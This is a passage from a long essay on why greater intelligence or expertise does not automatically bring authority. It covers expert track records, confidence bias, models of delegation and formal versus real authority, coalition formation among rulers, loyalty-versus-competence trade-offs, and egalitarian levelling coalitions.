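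Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer at the time can sometimes check it later. Hardly anyone today could work out whether Santa Fe will see an eclipse of the sun on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer has some special way of knowing. Similarly, a driver who can't repair a car can tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. There are usually so many possible repairs that the mechanic is unlikely to have chosen the right one by luck. Once a few experts have proved themselves in this way, people have some reason to trust the students those experts train and the colleagues they recommend.

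Plato's navigator could use this method by telling the crew when they would next sight land. After several correct predictions, even the sailors who deny that navigation is an art would have trouble explaining his success. Someone who claims she would govern better than the present rulers has a harder time proving it. The public sees the results of the government's policies but not what hers would have achieved, so she may need power before she can show that she deserves it. She also usually has no series of trials comparable to the hundreds of patients on whom a doctor can prove her skill.

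Goldman calls his conclusions mixed. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate two expert witnesses' records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling disputes between experts by studying the issue themselves. It is more pessimistic than he is about how reliably they can reach a better-justified judgment at all.

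### Confidence as a false signal

A confident manner is much easier to observe than a track record, and it influences groups even on problems with a provable answer. In a 1997 experiment described by Trouche and colleagues, Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. In 24 pairs the more confident member was right, and all 24 adopted that member's answer. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven adopted the wrong answer.

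In four of the eleven groups in the Neuchâtel study that had a member with the right answer, the most confident person was wrong, but the group still came round to the right answer. Trouche and colleagues had chosen a puzzle on which argument was likely to matter most, and they counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it. In many other experiments, people choose from a list, so some of those with the right answer have only guessed it and can't defend it. The Neuchâtel result shows that people can follow a good argument against a confident opponent, but not that they usually do so in meetings, where the problem is less clear and the person who is right may say nothing. In a 2013 experiment that Trouche and colleagues discuss, Aramovich and Larson found that people who alone had the right answer often kept it to themselves if they were unsure of it.

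Groups can mistake assertiveness for ability. Anderson and Kilduff (2009) ran two studies of how groups see assertive members. In one, as PsyBlog explains, groups were filmed competing against each other at maths problems. *Survival of the loudest*, in Management Issues, reports Anderson's finding that members in the top quarter for assertiveness gave answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the bottom quarter. The two sets of people were equally competent, but their groups thought the assertive ones were more able.

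This mistake is easy to make because someone who offers nearly twice as many answers looks more useful, and listeners who don't check the answers have little else to judge by. It might also help to explain why Judge, Colbert and Ilies found that leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed than to their scores on a written test. If groups choose leaders partly for their confidence, an able person who admits to being unsure will be at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is probably greater in politics than in arithmetic, because people can't settle a political argument by redoing a calculation.

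### Giving unequal opinions equal weight

Even good information about who is more accurate may not be enough. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, with pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China. As Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight* describes the task, each person saw two pictures of six nearly identical circles and had to say which picture contained a circle that was slightly darker than the rest. They did this 256 times, answering separately. When their answers differed, one of them saw the other's answer and made the final decision. (All the participants were men.)

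The best policy is to weight each opinion by its reliability. In all three countries, people gave the two opinions nearly equal weight, whatever the real difference in ability, so the less accurate partner listened too little and the more accurate partner listened too much. This continued even when the researchers told the pairs how much they differed in accuracy, and when they paid the pairs for being accurate together.

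It can make a pair's decisions much worse. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reviews an earlier experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people also had to agree on what they had briefly seen. When they had similar eyesight for the task, their joint decisions were more accurate than those of the better one alone. When one had much worse eyesight for it, their joint decisions were no more accurate than the better one's.

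Bahrami and colleagues' results fit a simple model in which each partner reports only how sure he is. His confidence depends on both how strong the evidence looked and how reliable his eyes are, and a listener who hears "I'm fairly sure" can't separate the two. If the better partner's sensitivity is *s*₁, the other's is *s*₂, and they go with whoever is surer, the pair's sensitivity is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. This is higher than *s*₁ only if *s*₂ is more than about 41 per cent of *s*₁. The better observer gains about 6 per cent with a partner who is half as sensitive, but loses about 15 per cent with one who is a fifth as sensitive, and would then do better to decide alone.

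The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may nevertheless treat their partners as equals to avoid conflict or to spread the responsibility for a difficult decision. Someone could have either motive even while knowing exactly which partner was better. These experiments concern small judgments about circles and patterns, so they don't show that passengers give their own opinions the same weight as the pilot's. But they show that people can know who is more accurate and still defer to that person less than that person's accuracy would justify. Researchers have used similar methods to study how people weigh advice from algorithms.

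### When to let the better-informed person decide

Everyone in the experiments described so far wanted the right answer. In many real cases, people hesitate to follow an expert because they suspect the expert wants something else, and refusing to defer may then be sensible.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert will reveal to a decision-maker with different aims. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared asking for the expert's advice with letting the expert decide. A version of Plato's ship shows how their models work.

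Suppose the best course for the captain lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers are further north. The captain knows only that every point is equally likely, while the navigator knows which point is best. But the navigator wants to land closer to his home town, so he always prefers a course that is further north by an amount *b*, which is his bias. The captain knows how large *b* is. The captain's loss is the square of the distance between the course they steer and the best course for him, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

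If the captain lets the navigator steer, the ship is always *b* too far north and the loss is *b*². If he ignores the navigator, his best option is to aim for the middle of the scale, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The captain could also ask for advice and then decide for himself. But if he believed the navigator, the navigator would report a course that was *b* too far north. If the captain expected this and subtracted *b*, the navigator would exaggerate more. The navigator therefore can't credibly give precise advice, but he can still give vague advice honestly. With a bias of 0.1, he can credibly say whether the best course is below or above 0.3. The captain then steers for the middle of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the best course is exactly 0.3, the navigator would like to steer 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. He prefers 0.15 when the best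 course is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

A smaller bias allows more ranges and so more exact advice. For the navigator to have no reason to lie at any boundary, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges, they fit on the scale only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When the navigator says as much as he credibly can, *N* is the largest whole number that meets this condition, and the captain's average loss is

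1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first part is what he would lose with *N* equal ranges, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

| Navigator's bias | Ranges | Loss if the captain ignores him | Loss if the captain consults him | Loss if the navigator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
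| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of 0.1, the captain should let the navigator steer, even though he knows the ship will end up further north than he wants. At 0.3, the captain learns nothing from the navigator's advice, because the navigator would call for a northerly course whatever he knew. Letting the navigator steer would be worse than guessing, so the captain should keep the decision.

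Asking for advice and then deciding for oneself is never the best choice here. Whenever there are at least two ranges, the second part of the formula alone is at least *b*², so the captain loses more by consulting the navigator than by delegating. The information the navigator holds back when consulted hurts the captain more than the navigator's bias would under delegation. Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice is worthless, and above about 0.29, delegating is worse than ignoring the navigator.

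It can therefore be rational to refuse to obey someone who knows more, even if you recognise his ability and don't envy it. The navigator in this example already knows everything about the course, and being cleverer would not help him win the captain over, because the loss from his bias would be the same. The captain has more reason to obey when he knows less himself, just as passengers in a storm have good reason to obey a pilot whose motives they would question on a calm day. If the range of possible courses were twice as wide, the loss from guessing would be four times as large, and the captain should accept a bias of up to about 0.58.

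The captain may also be unable to check what the navigator wants. Suppose that nine navigators in ten share his aims completely and the tenth has a bias of 1, the whole length of the scale. If the captain hands over the helm, his average loss is 0.1, which is worse than guessing, even though the navigator is very probably loyal. But the captain should still listen. A disloyal navigator would always ask for the most northerly course he could get, so the captain can believe a report of a more southerly one. If he follows every report up to about 0.76 and steers 0.76 whenever the report is higher, his average loss falls to about 0.02. People who can't check an adviser's aims can therefore refuse to give him authority and still gain a great deal from what he knows.

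Limits can help when the captain knows the bias too. In the example with a bias of 0.3, he could promise to let the navigator choose any course up to 0.7. The navigator would use his knowledge when the best course was well to the south and would choose 0.7 otherwise. The average loss would be 0.054, lower than for any of the choices in the table. Bengt Holmström analysed such arrangements in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). They work only if the captain keeps his promise when he would rather interfere. Similar arrangements are common in practice. A hospital lets a surgeon decide how to operate but requires the patient's consent first, and a company lets a manager spend up to a fixed sum without asking.

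The model leaves out much that affects trust in practice. The captain and navigator deal with each other only once, so the navigator has no reputation to lose, and the captain has no second navigator's report to compare. Repeated dealings or a second report would make it easier to rely on a biased adviser. But the captain does know that the navigator is well informed and, in the basic version, exactly how biased he is, whereas a real captain often has to judge ability and motives at the same time. When the advice turns out badly, he may not be able to tell whether the adviser was ignorant or serving himself.

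### How an adviser can gain real authority

In the examples above, the captain openly chooses whether to hand over the helm. But people who know more sometimes gain control without anyone giving it to them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain how a subordinate can gain real authority over decisions while the superior keeps the formal authority to make them.

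They consider a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. Some would be disastrous, and nobody can tell which without investigating. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the superior does, she picks the one that suits her best. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his favourite, and the superior accepts it as long as their aims overlap enough that it is better, on average, than doing nothing. If neither does, they do nothing.

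Suppose the superior informs herself about 20 per cent of decisions and the subordinate about 60 per cent. She makes a real choice in 20 per cent of cases. In another 48 per cent (60 per cent of the remaining 80), she approves what he proposes. She is formally in charge of every decision, but he determines more than twice as many outcomes as she does.

She may even prefer this. Finding out about projects takes effort, and the subordinate will put in more if he expects her to accept his proposals. A superior who examines everything gets her own way more often, but she discourages him from looking for good projects, because she might overrule him. Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior can convince her subordinates that she will not interfere by having so many of them that she has too little time to examine each one's work. Urgent decisions also give more control to whoever already has the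 facts.

The subordinate's control has limits. If his aims move too far from his superior's, she will do better to reject every proposal she has not examined, and his knowledge will no longer give him any influence over those decisions. She can also spend more time informing herself, or hire someone else to check his work. But first she has to notice that something is wrong, and she has been relying on him to tell her. A minister who signs whatever a trusted official puts on her desk could refuse at any time, and so could a manager who approves an AI system's recommendations without reading them. Neither is likely to refuse without an independent way to tell which proposals are bad.

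## How coalitions keep the ablest individual from ruling

An official can control a minister's decisions as long as nobody else is competing for her trust, but usually somebody is. The third step from intelligence to command is winning allies, and it can fail even when everyone agrees on who is ablest, because those who would lose by that person's rise can unite against them. Socrates told Callicles that the many are stronger than the one. But an alliance of weaker people can break down if the strongest person buys off one of them, or if they distrust each other more than they fear him.

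### Who ends up in the ruling group

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when such an alliance holds in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each person has a power score, which might stand for soldiers, money or followers, and a group's power is the sum of its members' scores. A group with more than half the total power can throw everyone else out. Those who remain can then do the same to each other, until no group wants to continue. The last group left divides the spoils in proportion to its members' power, and everyone outside it gets nothing. Each person therefore wants to be in the final group, and wants its other members to have as little power as possible.

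In this model, no one can be held to a promise. The strongest person can promise to share the spoils with an ally and then throw the ally out. Boix and Svolik (2009) explain why real dictators have the same problem. An independent authority that could enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies would also be a check on the power they want to keep to themselves.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup has both the strength and the incentive to throw out the rest. People will not join a plot if they can see that they would be thrown out next, so a subgroup is a threat only if it would itself be self-enforcing. We can therefore work out which coalitions are self-enforcing by starting with the smallest groups and moving up.

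- One person alone is always self-enforcing.
- Two people of unequal power never are, because the stronger would throw out the weaker.
- Three people of unequal power are self-enforcing if none of them is stronger than the other two together.

Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and call them Three, Four and Five. Any two could throw out the third. But if Four and Five threw out Three, Five would then throw out Four, so Four refuses to take part. Three refuses to plot with either of the others for the same reason, so all three stay.

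Now add Ten, who is twice as strong as anybody else. The total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. Ten needs only one ally. With Five's help, for example, he could throw out Three and Four, but he would then throw out Five too. Joining him would be no safer with a second ally, because he is stronger than even the strongest pair, Four and Five, and could throw out both. So nobody has a reason to side with him. Three, Four and Five have 12 between them, which is just enough, and they can rely on each other, so they throw out Ten and rule.

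With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest person joins the ruling coalition. Two, Four and Seven could beat Ten by 13 to 10, a bigger margin than in the first example. But Seven is stronger than Two and Four together and would turn on them next, so they refuse. Four, Seven and Ten can rule together safely, because Ten is weaker than the other two combined, and if any two removed the third, the stronger would then remove the weaker. These three have 21 of the 23 points, so they throw out Two.

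Ten has the same power in both examples. He does better in the second, even though his rivals have more power in total, because they are too unequal to trust each other without him.

If Ten in the first example becomes Thirteen, he has 13 of 25 points, more than the other three put together. He needs no allies, so it no longer matters that nobody can trust him, and he rules alone.

The strongest person can therefore rule alone only if he has more power than everyone else combined. Otherwise he can rule only as part of a self-enforcing coalition, in which he must not be stronger than the other members combined. If several self-enforcing coalitions have enough power to win, the one with the least total power rules, because any two of them have a member in common, who gets a larger share in the weaker one.

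Extra power can therefore harm a person. Alongside Three, Four and Five, a fourth person with any power between 5 and 12 gets nothing. If his power were 4.5, Three and Four would choose to rule with him because he would be weaker than Five, and he would receive 39 per cent of the spoils. Ten would gain by giving up more than half of his power, if the others could see that he couldn't take it back.

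These results depend heavily on the assumption that promises are not binding. When Three, Four and Five rule, Three gets a quarter of the spoils. If a court could enforce the deal, Ten could offer Three 30 per cent and keep 70 for himself, and together they would have 13 of the 22 points. Four and Five could make Three a better offer, but all three weaker members would have to stay together, while Ten needs to win over only one of them. A strong person is a safer partner if he can bind himself to keep his promises. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, describes a 2008 model by Roger Myerson in which a leader wins his lieutenants' support by accepting constitutional limits on his authority. Without those limits, they could not be sure that he would reward them once he had won.

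### Stalin and Beria

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use their model to interpret what happened in the Soviet leadership after Stalin died in March 1953. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the security police, seemed the most powerful of the remaining leaders. In June his colleagues, among them Nikita Khrushchev and Georgy Malenkov, had him arrested, and in December they had him shot.

Adding Twenty to the first example shows how one death might have this effect. The other four have 22 points between them, so they could throw Twenty out, but only with Ten's help. Ten refuses because he knows that Three, Four and Five would then turn on him. Twenty can't form a smaller ruling group either, because he is stronger than any three of the others together and they would not trust him. So all five stay in the ruling group. When Twenty dies, Ten loses the protection of his presence, and Three, Four and Five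 throw Ten out.

The model fits Beria's fall, but nobody measured these men's power, and it is easy to find scores that fit a known outcome. The five-person example also implies that nobody loses his place while Twenty is alive, but Stalin had Nikolai Voznesensky, a member of the Politburo, shot in 1950. The model could allow for this if the balance of power had shifted by then, but allowing for such shifts makes the model harder to test.

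### Applying the model to intelligence

The model's scores measure power, so applying it to intelligence extends it. Intelligence cannot simply replace power in the sums, because it does not add up in the same way. Three ordinary men may well overpower a champion wrestler, but a grandmaster will still beat three ordinary chess players who discuss every move.

Intelligence matters in the model only if it adds to someone's power, as it does for a general whose clever victories bring him a larger army. Judging by the weak correlation between intelligence and leadership, the cleverest member of a ruling group will often not be the most powerful. That could even be an advantage, because a clever person with modest power is a more attractive ally than one with an army.

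The model also assumes that everyone can see equally far ahead. Ten fails because Five can work out that he would throw her out too once Three and Four were gone. If she thought only one move ahead, or if Ten could convince her that he wouldn't turn on her, she would join him and he would soon rule alone. Someone who reasons better than everybody else might get past a coalition in this way, but the model can't be used to estimate how often that would work, because everyone in it reasons equally well. It also assumes that each member has separate aims, which may be wrong for copies of the same AI system.

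### Why rulers choose loyal deputies over able ones

Ability can also keep a person from becoming a ruler's deputy. Egorov and Sonin argue that a ruler may prefer an incompetent deputy because a competent one is more likely to betray him. Rulers have good reason to worry about the people close to them. In a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik, which Egorov and Sonin cite, coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

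In their model, a ruler faces a plot that may be weak or strong. A weak plot fails whatever anyone does, while a strong one succeeds only if the ruler's deputy joins it. The deputy's job is to tell the ruler which kind it is, so that the ruler doesn't waste money and troops on harmless enemies. Every deputy recognises a strong plot, but an able deputy is better at recognising a weak one.

Suppose half of all plots are weak. An able deputy dismisses 90 per cent of weak plots, while a dull one dismisses only 20 per cent and raises the alarm about the rest. When the able deputy thinks a plot is strong, he is right about 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent for the dull one.

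The plotters now offer the deputy a bribe, which he will receive only if they win. If they lose, the ruler punishes him. Write θ for the chance that a plot is weak, λ for the chance that the deputy recognises a weak plot, and *c* for the cost of the punishment to him. When the plot looks strong to him, he will change sides for any bribe larger than

*c*(1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ).

If the punishment for treason is as bad for a deputy as losing ten years' pay, the able deputy will betray the ruler for anything above one year's pay, while the dull deputy will hold out for more than eight. The able deputy is easier to bribe, even if he likes the ruler just as much, because he is better at telling when treason will succeed.

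This is worse than the captain's problem with his biased navigator, because the deputy's skill is what makes him dangerous. A contract can't easily solve the problem, because a ruler who has lost power can't punish the deputy who betrayed him. Contracts work better in a company, since courts can still enforce them after the chief executive has gone. Still, Egorov and Sonin suggest that something similar may happen in business. They mention Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, who surrounded himself with incompetent loyalists, possibly because he had seen the board of Goldman Sachs oust Jon Corzine in 1999.

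Much of the evidence that Egorov and Sonin review is from China. A 2019 study by Bai and Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. The political scientist Victor Shih calls Mao's appointments in his last years a "coalition of the weak". Mattingly (2022) studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that when the regime's worries shifted from foreign enemies to domestic ones, it favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience. This is the most direct support for the argument, because the same regime chose different officers when it feared different enemies. The purges are harder to interpret, because the Cultural Revolution was hostile to experts on principle, and its leaders might have removed able people without calculating who would betray them.

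Rulers can sometimes avoid choosing between able and loyal subordinates. A 2015 study by Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim concluded that the Chinese Communist Party after Mao did so by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them within the party. But other researchers found that nepotism played a major role in promotions at the very top, where a disloyal colleague would be most dangerous.

Rulers who choose deputies for loyalty rather than competence hear too little about what is going on. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceausescu called a mass meeting to show how much support he had, and the video shows him surprised by the crowd's anger. Egorov and Sonin also think that Vladimir Putin relied on poor intelligence about Ukraine, and about his own forces, when he ordered the invasion of 2022. A ruler may keep able people out for years and then fall, or lose a war, because he lacked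 their advice. That does not give the able people power, however. A ruler who expects a coup this year may also reasonably worry more about that than about a mistake he might make in ten years.

### Levelling coalitions

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that somebody will rule and ask who it will be. In some small societies, lower-ranked people combine to stop anybody from ruling at all, by holding down anyone who tries. Such an alliance is called a levelling coalition.

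The anthropologist Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, used a cross-cultural survey to argue that these coalitions explain why many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people seem to live without rulers, at least in relations between adult men. This is puzzling because the African great apes have marked hierarchies, and so do human kingdoms and states. Earlier anthropologists had mostly explained the lack of rulers by circumstances that nobody intended, such as always being on the move, which keeps people from piling up wealth. Boehm objected that egalitarian societies exist in too many different settings for this to be enough, since some are settled farmers and others keep herds. He argued that their members deliberately keep themselves equal and disapprove of bossy leaders in particular.

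He called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate their leaders. A review of his later book *Hierarchy in the Forest* in American Scientist explains that he chose the phrase so that readers would not think these societies lacked competition or social order. Individuals still want to dominate, but the rest of the group watches for this and acts together to suppress it.

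*BOEHM*, a set of university notes on Boehm's work, lists the sanctions a group can use against an overbearing man, roughly from mildest to most severe. People greet him coolly, criticise him and make fun of him. If he gives orders, they openly disobey. They may then shun him, move away and leave him behind, or drive him out. As a last resort, they kill him.

P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, which reprints parts of the article, includes examples of such killings. Aboriginal communities in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, traditionally killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, got rid of a man who was quarrelsome and "strong in magic" by handing him over to a vengeance party from a neighbouring group. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had been making his own deals with outsiders.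 A !Kung community in southern Africa might execute a man for extreme aggression.

A strong man in these societies has no bodyguards or police to protect him. Weapons also reduce the advantage of strength, since a weaker man can kill a stronger one from a distance or while he sleeps. Woodburn, an anthropologist whom Boehm cites, thought that the risk of a stealthy killing was a powerful levelling force among the Hadza of Tanzania, even when only one person wanted revenge. Killing a man is harder where families feud, because his relatives may retaliate, but his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

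Boehm left out some killings that might have helped his argument. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed people they considered sorcerers, who tended to be people others saw as unusually aggressive. But the anthropologist who studied the Gebusi did not think they consciously chose aggressive people, so Boehm did not count these killings as deliberate levelling.

The men in these examples offended by being aggressive or by acting on their own authority, and nothing suggests that anyone killed them for being clever. Levelling coalitions usually let able people have influence. In the hunter-gatherer groups compared in *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), people respected good hunters and speakers and asked them for advice, but nobody had to take it. Arrogance or a desire for wealth could disqualify someone from leading. The cleverest person in such a group might change many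 of its decisions by giving good advice and still have no authority over anyone. That person would have more influence than the navigator on Plato's ship, whom nobody consults.

It is less obvious why a levelling coalition does not become a ruling group itself. Three, Four and Five enjoy the spoils after throwing out Ten, but a camp of hunter-gatherers may have little to take. Ronay (2025) points out in *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* that people who must share their meat and carry whatever they own gain little from dominating others. A ruler can also lose all his followers, because anyone who feels oppressed can move to another camp.

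### How common levelling is

Thomson and colleagues studied how four African hunter-gatherer peoples stay equal: the Hadza, the Mbuti, the San (who include the !Kung) and the Okiek. They coded 666 paragraphs from 73 documents in a database of anthropological writing for information about equality, and had a second person recode a tenth of the paragraphs. They identified six practices that help keep people equal.

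1. People move camp often and can leave a group they dislike.
2. Everybody has access to the land, materials and skills needed to make a living.
3. They share food and possessions widely, often under heavy pressure.
4. Leaders are informal and cannot force anyone to obey.
5. Groups settle decisions and disputes by consensus.
6. People enforce the norms of equality through ritual, ridicule, exclusion and other sanctions.

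In three of the four peoples, coalitions suppressed attempts at hierarchy. The exception was the Okiek, who traditionally stored honey and passed hives and livestock from father to son. About half of the relevant paragraphs on the Hadza mentioned moving camp, compared with 5 per cent of those on the Okiek. These percentages measure only how often anthropologists wrote about a practice, but they fit the idea that it is harder to stop people from dominating others, or to get away from them, where there is property to defend. When some !Kung settled in one place, they developed more centralised leadership and larger differences in wealth. Boehm seems to be right that people suppress hierarchy on purpose, but being able to leave also helps them do so.

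The four peoples are not typical of hunter-gatherers. Thomson and colleagues first searched the database for material on status and class among 73 hunter-gatherer cultures around the world. The first 400 paragraphs they read rarely mentioned equality and more often described some kind of hierarchy, though the search terms may partly explain this. The researchers then chose African groups because earlier work had described them as among the most egalitarian. Most of the fieldwork dates from 1950 to 1985.

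Researchers also dispute how closely such peoples resemble our ancestors. According to Thomson and colleagues, Singh and Glowacki (2022) argue that modern hunter-gatherers are a poor guide because many live on marginal land and deal with farming neighbours. Singh and Glowacki think that many groups were settled, unequal and capable of large-scale cooperation long before agriculture. David Graeber and David Wengrow made a similar case in 2021, using archaeological evidence from the past 20,000 years, and doubted that the term "egalitarian society" has a clear meaning. If they are right, levelling coalitions may never have been the norm among humans. That would weaken Boehm's account of human evolution, but such coalitions have still worked in several societies, which shows that a person stronger or abler than everyone around them need not end up in charge.

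In 2008, the theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets and two colleagues modeled how such alliances could have evolved. In their model, members of a group fight over status or mates, and others may join either side. Members remember who helped them and become more willing to help in return. If they notice enough of each other's fights and are persuasive enough in asking for help, alliances can appear quite suddenly. If children also inherit their parents' allies, one alliance can grow to include the whole group.

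A second model, which Gavrilets published in 2012, explains why anyone would help a stranger against a bully. A strong individual who takes food from a weak one will have more offspring, and they will compete with everyone else's. Bystanders therefore gain if someone stops him, especially in a small group, where he is a larger part of the competition. As long as coalitions are effective enough against bullies, a tendency to side with the victim can spread. Both models show that levelling could have evolved through self-interest, but they don't establish that it did.

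Ronay argues that groups become more tolerant of dominant leaders when they are competing with other groups. Surveys link support for such leaders to conflict and economic uncertainty, and in experiments, prompting people to think about terrorist attacks or civil conflict increased their support. Tolerance of aggressive people can also depend on where food is found. The Yanomamö of Brazil and Venezuela get much of their animal protein from a few rich bends in the rivers, which an aggressive group can seize and defend, so a man's aggression may help his allies more than it harms them. An able person whom a group would resist in quiet times may therefore find allies when the group feels threatened, particularly if he is good at fighting.

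## Why people resist being ranked below a better reasoner

A coalition has an obvious reason to stop an able person from controlling its members, but people also reject good advice from someone who could never control them. Suppose a nurse points out, in front of a group of students, that a senior surgeon has the dose wrong. Thanking her and correcting it would help the patient, but it would also show everyone that she knew better. The surgeon might brush her off to protect his reputation, and the patient would get the wrong dose.

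According to the status explanation, people refuse because accepting another person's judgement can mean accepting a lower rank. Status is a person's standing in other people's eyes, and people can care about it even when no job or money depends on it. The surgeon may know the nurse is right and trust her completely, yet still refuse to let her correct him. The same motive might help explain why people in the experiments by Mahmoodi and colleagues gave a more accurate partner too little weight, even after learning how accurate that partner was.

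### Dominance and prestige

People don't always mind being outranked. They pay for lessons with great violinists and tell their friends about it. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain this by distinguishing two routes to high rank: dominance, which is deference taken by force or threat, and prestige, which is deference freely given to skill. According to the essay *Social Status*, people avoid a dominant person, who takes privileges as a right, but seek out a prestigious person and offer privileges willingly.

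The theory starts from the idea that someone who copies the best hunter in camp will learn more than someone who copies a hunter at random. But learning to track an antelope takes a long time near the expert, watching and asking questions, and the expert has little reason to put up with this. Learners therefore offer something in return, such as praise, help or a respectful manner. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection favoured people who ingratiated themselves, because they got closer to the most skilled people and copied them more accurately. Newcomers could then save time by noticing whom everyone else deferred to, though they would also inherit any mistakes the others had made in choosing.

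On this account, people defer to an expert in exchange for access to his skill. An expert who starts giving orders changes that exchange, because obeying an order requires the learner to give something up and may teach him nothing. The learner can stop deferring and go to another expert. If the first expert threatens him to make him stay, that is dominance, and the learner has the usual reasons to resist it.

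The theory also implies that intelligence can bring only so much prestige. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025), a study of social networks in rural Colombia, notes that prestige typically depends on how well someone can benefit others. A brilliant reasoner whose ideas nobody can use or imitate has little to offer in exchange for deference.

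Still, prestige can bring influence. In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) use mathematical models to explore how it might help groups to cooperate. As an invented example, suppose ten people can each put €1 into a common fund, which triples the money and shares it equally among all ten. Anyone who contributes alone gets back 30 cents, losing 70. But if a respected member contributes and four others follow that lead without being ordered to, everyone gets €1.50, and the respected member is 50 cents better off.

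### Insulting the meat

*Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes a society that accepts the benefits of skill but not the rank that might come with it. Lee, an anthropologist, was studying how the !Kung of Botswana (who now prefer the name Ju/'hoansi) found their food. He did not share his own supplies with them because that would have spoiled the study, so they thought him a miser. To thank them at the end of his stay, he bought an ox for their Christmas feast. It weighed about 1,200 pounds, enough to give each of the 150 guests at least four pounds of meat.

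For days, visitors told Lee that the ox was a bag of bones. They said the guests would go home too hungry to dance, and one man known for his fierceness warned that people would fight over so little meat. Lee looked for a second animal without success and thought about spending Christmas alone in the bush. Then a man cut into the carcass and exposed fat about two inches thick. When Lee demanded an explanation, the man insisted that the ox was thin and sick. Everyone except Lee burst out laughing, and they ate the ox for two days and nights.

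Lee later learned that the !Kung treat their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed a large animal must not announce it. He sits quietly until somebody asks what he saw, then says he found nothing, or perhaps something tiny. The people who help him carry the meat home complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones, and he is supposed to agree. A hunter called Tomazo told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as "his servants or inferiors". The others refuse to accept this, he explained, "for someday his pride will make him kill somebody", so they insult his meat to make him gentle.

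Tomazo gives two motives. He objects to being treated as an inferior, which fits the status explanation, and he fears what a proud man might do, which is a reason to form a levelling coalition. The joke on Lee is just as hard to classify. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles and had sometimes cut off people who would not cooperate with him, so he had both an air of superiority and some real control. Nobody turned down the food in either case. The insults let the group benefit from a good hunter without treating him as a superior.

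### Pleasure at a high achiever's fall

Australians call resentment of successful people the tall poppy syndrome, after the idea of cutting down any poppy that grows above the rest. The psychologist Norman Feather studied it in *Attitudes Towards the High Achiever* (1989). In one of his studies, 531 high-school students in South Australia read about either a high-achieving or an average student who then did worse. They reported more pleasure at the high achiever's fall than at the average student's. They were also more pleased when the high achiever fell to the middle of the scale than when he fell to the bottom, which suggests they wanted him to be their equal more than they wanted him to suffer.

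The student in the story had no power over the students who read it, so fear of being controlled probably does not explain their reaction. But they were judging an imaginary person, and they could be more pleased by one fall than another without being very pleased by either. Feather also found later that people's reactions depend heavily on whether they think the successful person deserved to succeed, so some of what looks like envy may be a judgement about fairness.

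### Powerful people and expert advice

If people refuse advice to protect their rank, those who feel powerful should be especially reluctant to take it from experts, who are more serious rivals than beginners. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) tested this prediction in four experiments.

In the first, 107 students guessed the weights of three people from photographs and earned $1 for every guess within 10 pounds. They then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. Finally, they saw the photographs again, this time with another person's estimates, all of which were within 5 per cent of the truth, and could revise their guesses. Tost and colleagues measured how far they moved towards the advice:

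weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, sees another person's estimate of 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, which is best when both people are equally well informed. People who had written about having power ignored the advice in 66 per cent of their judgements, compared with 34 per cent for the supermarket group and 26 per cent for those who had written about lacking power.

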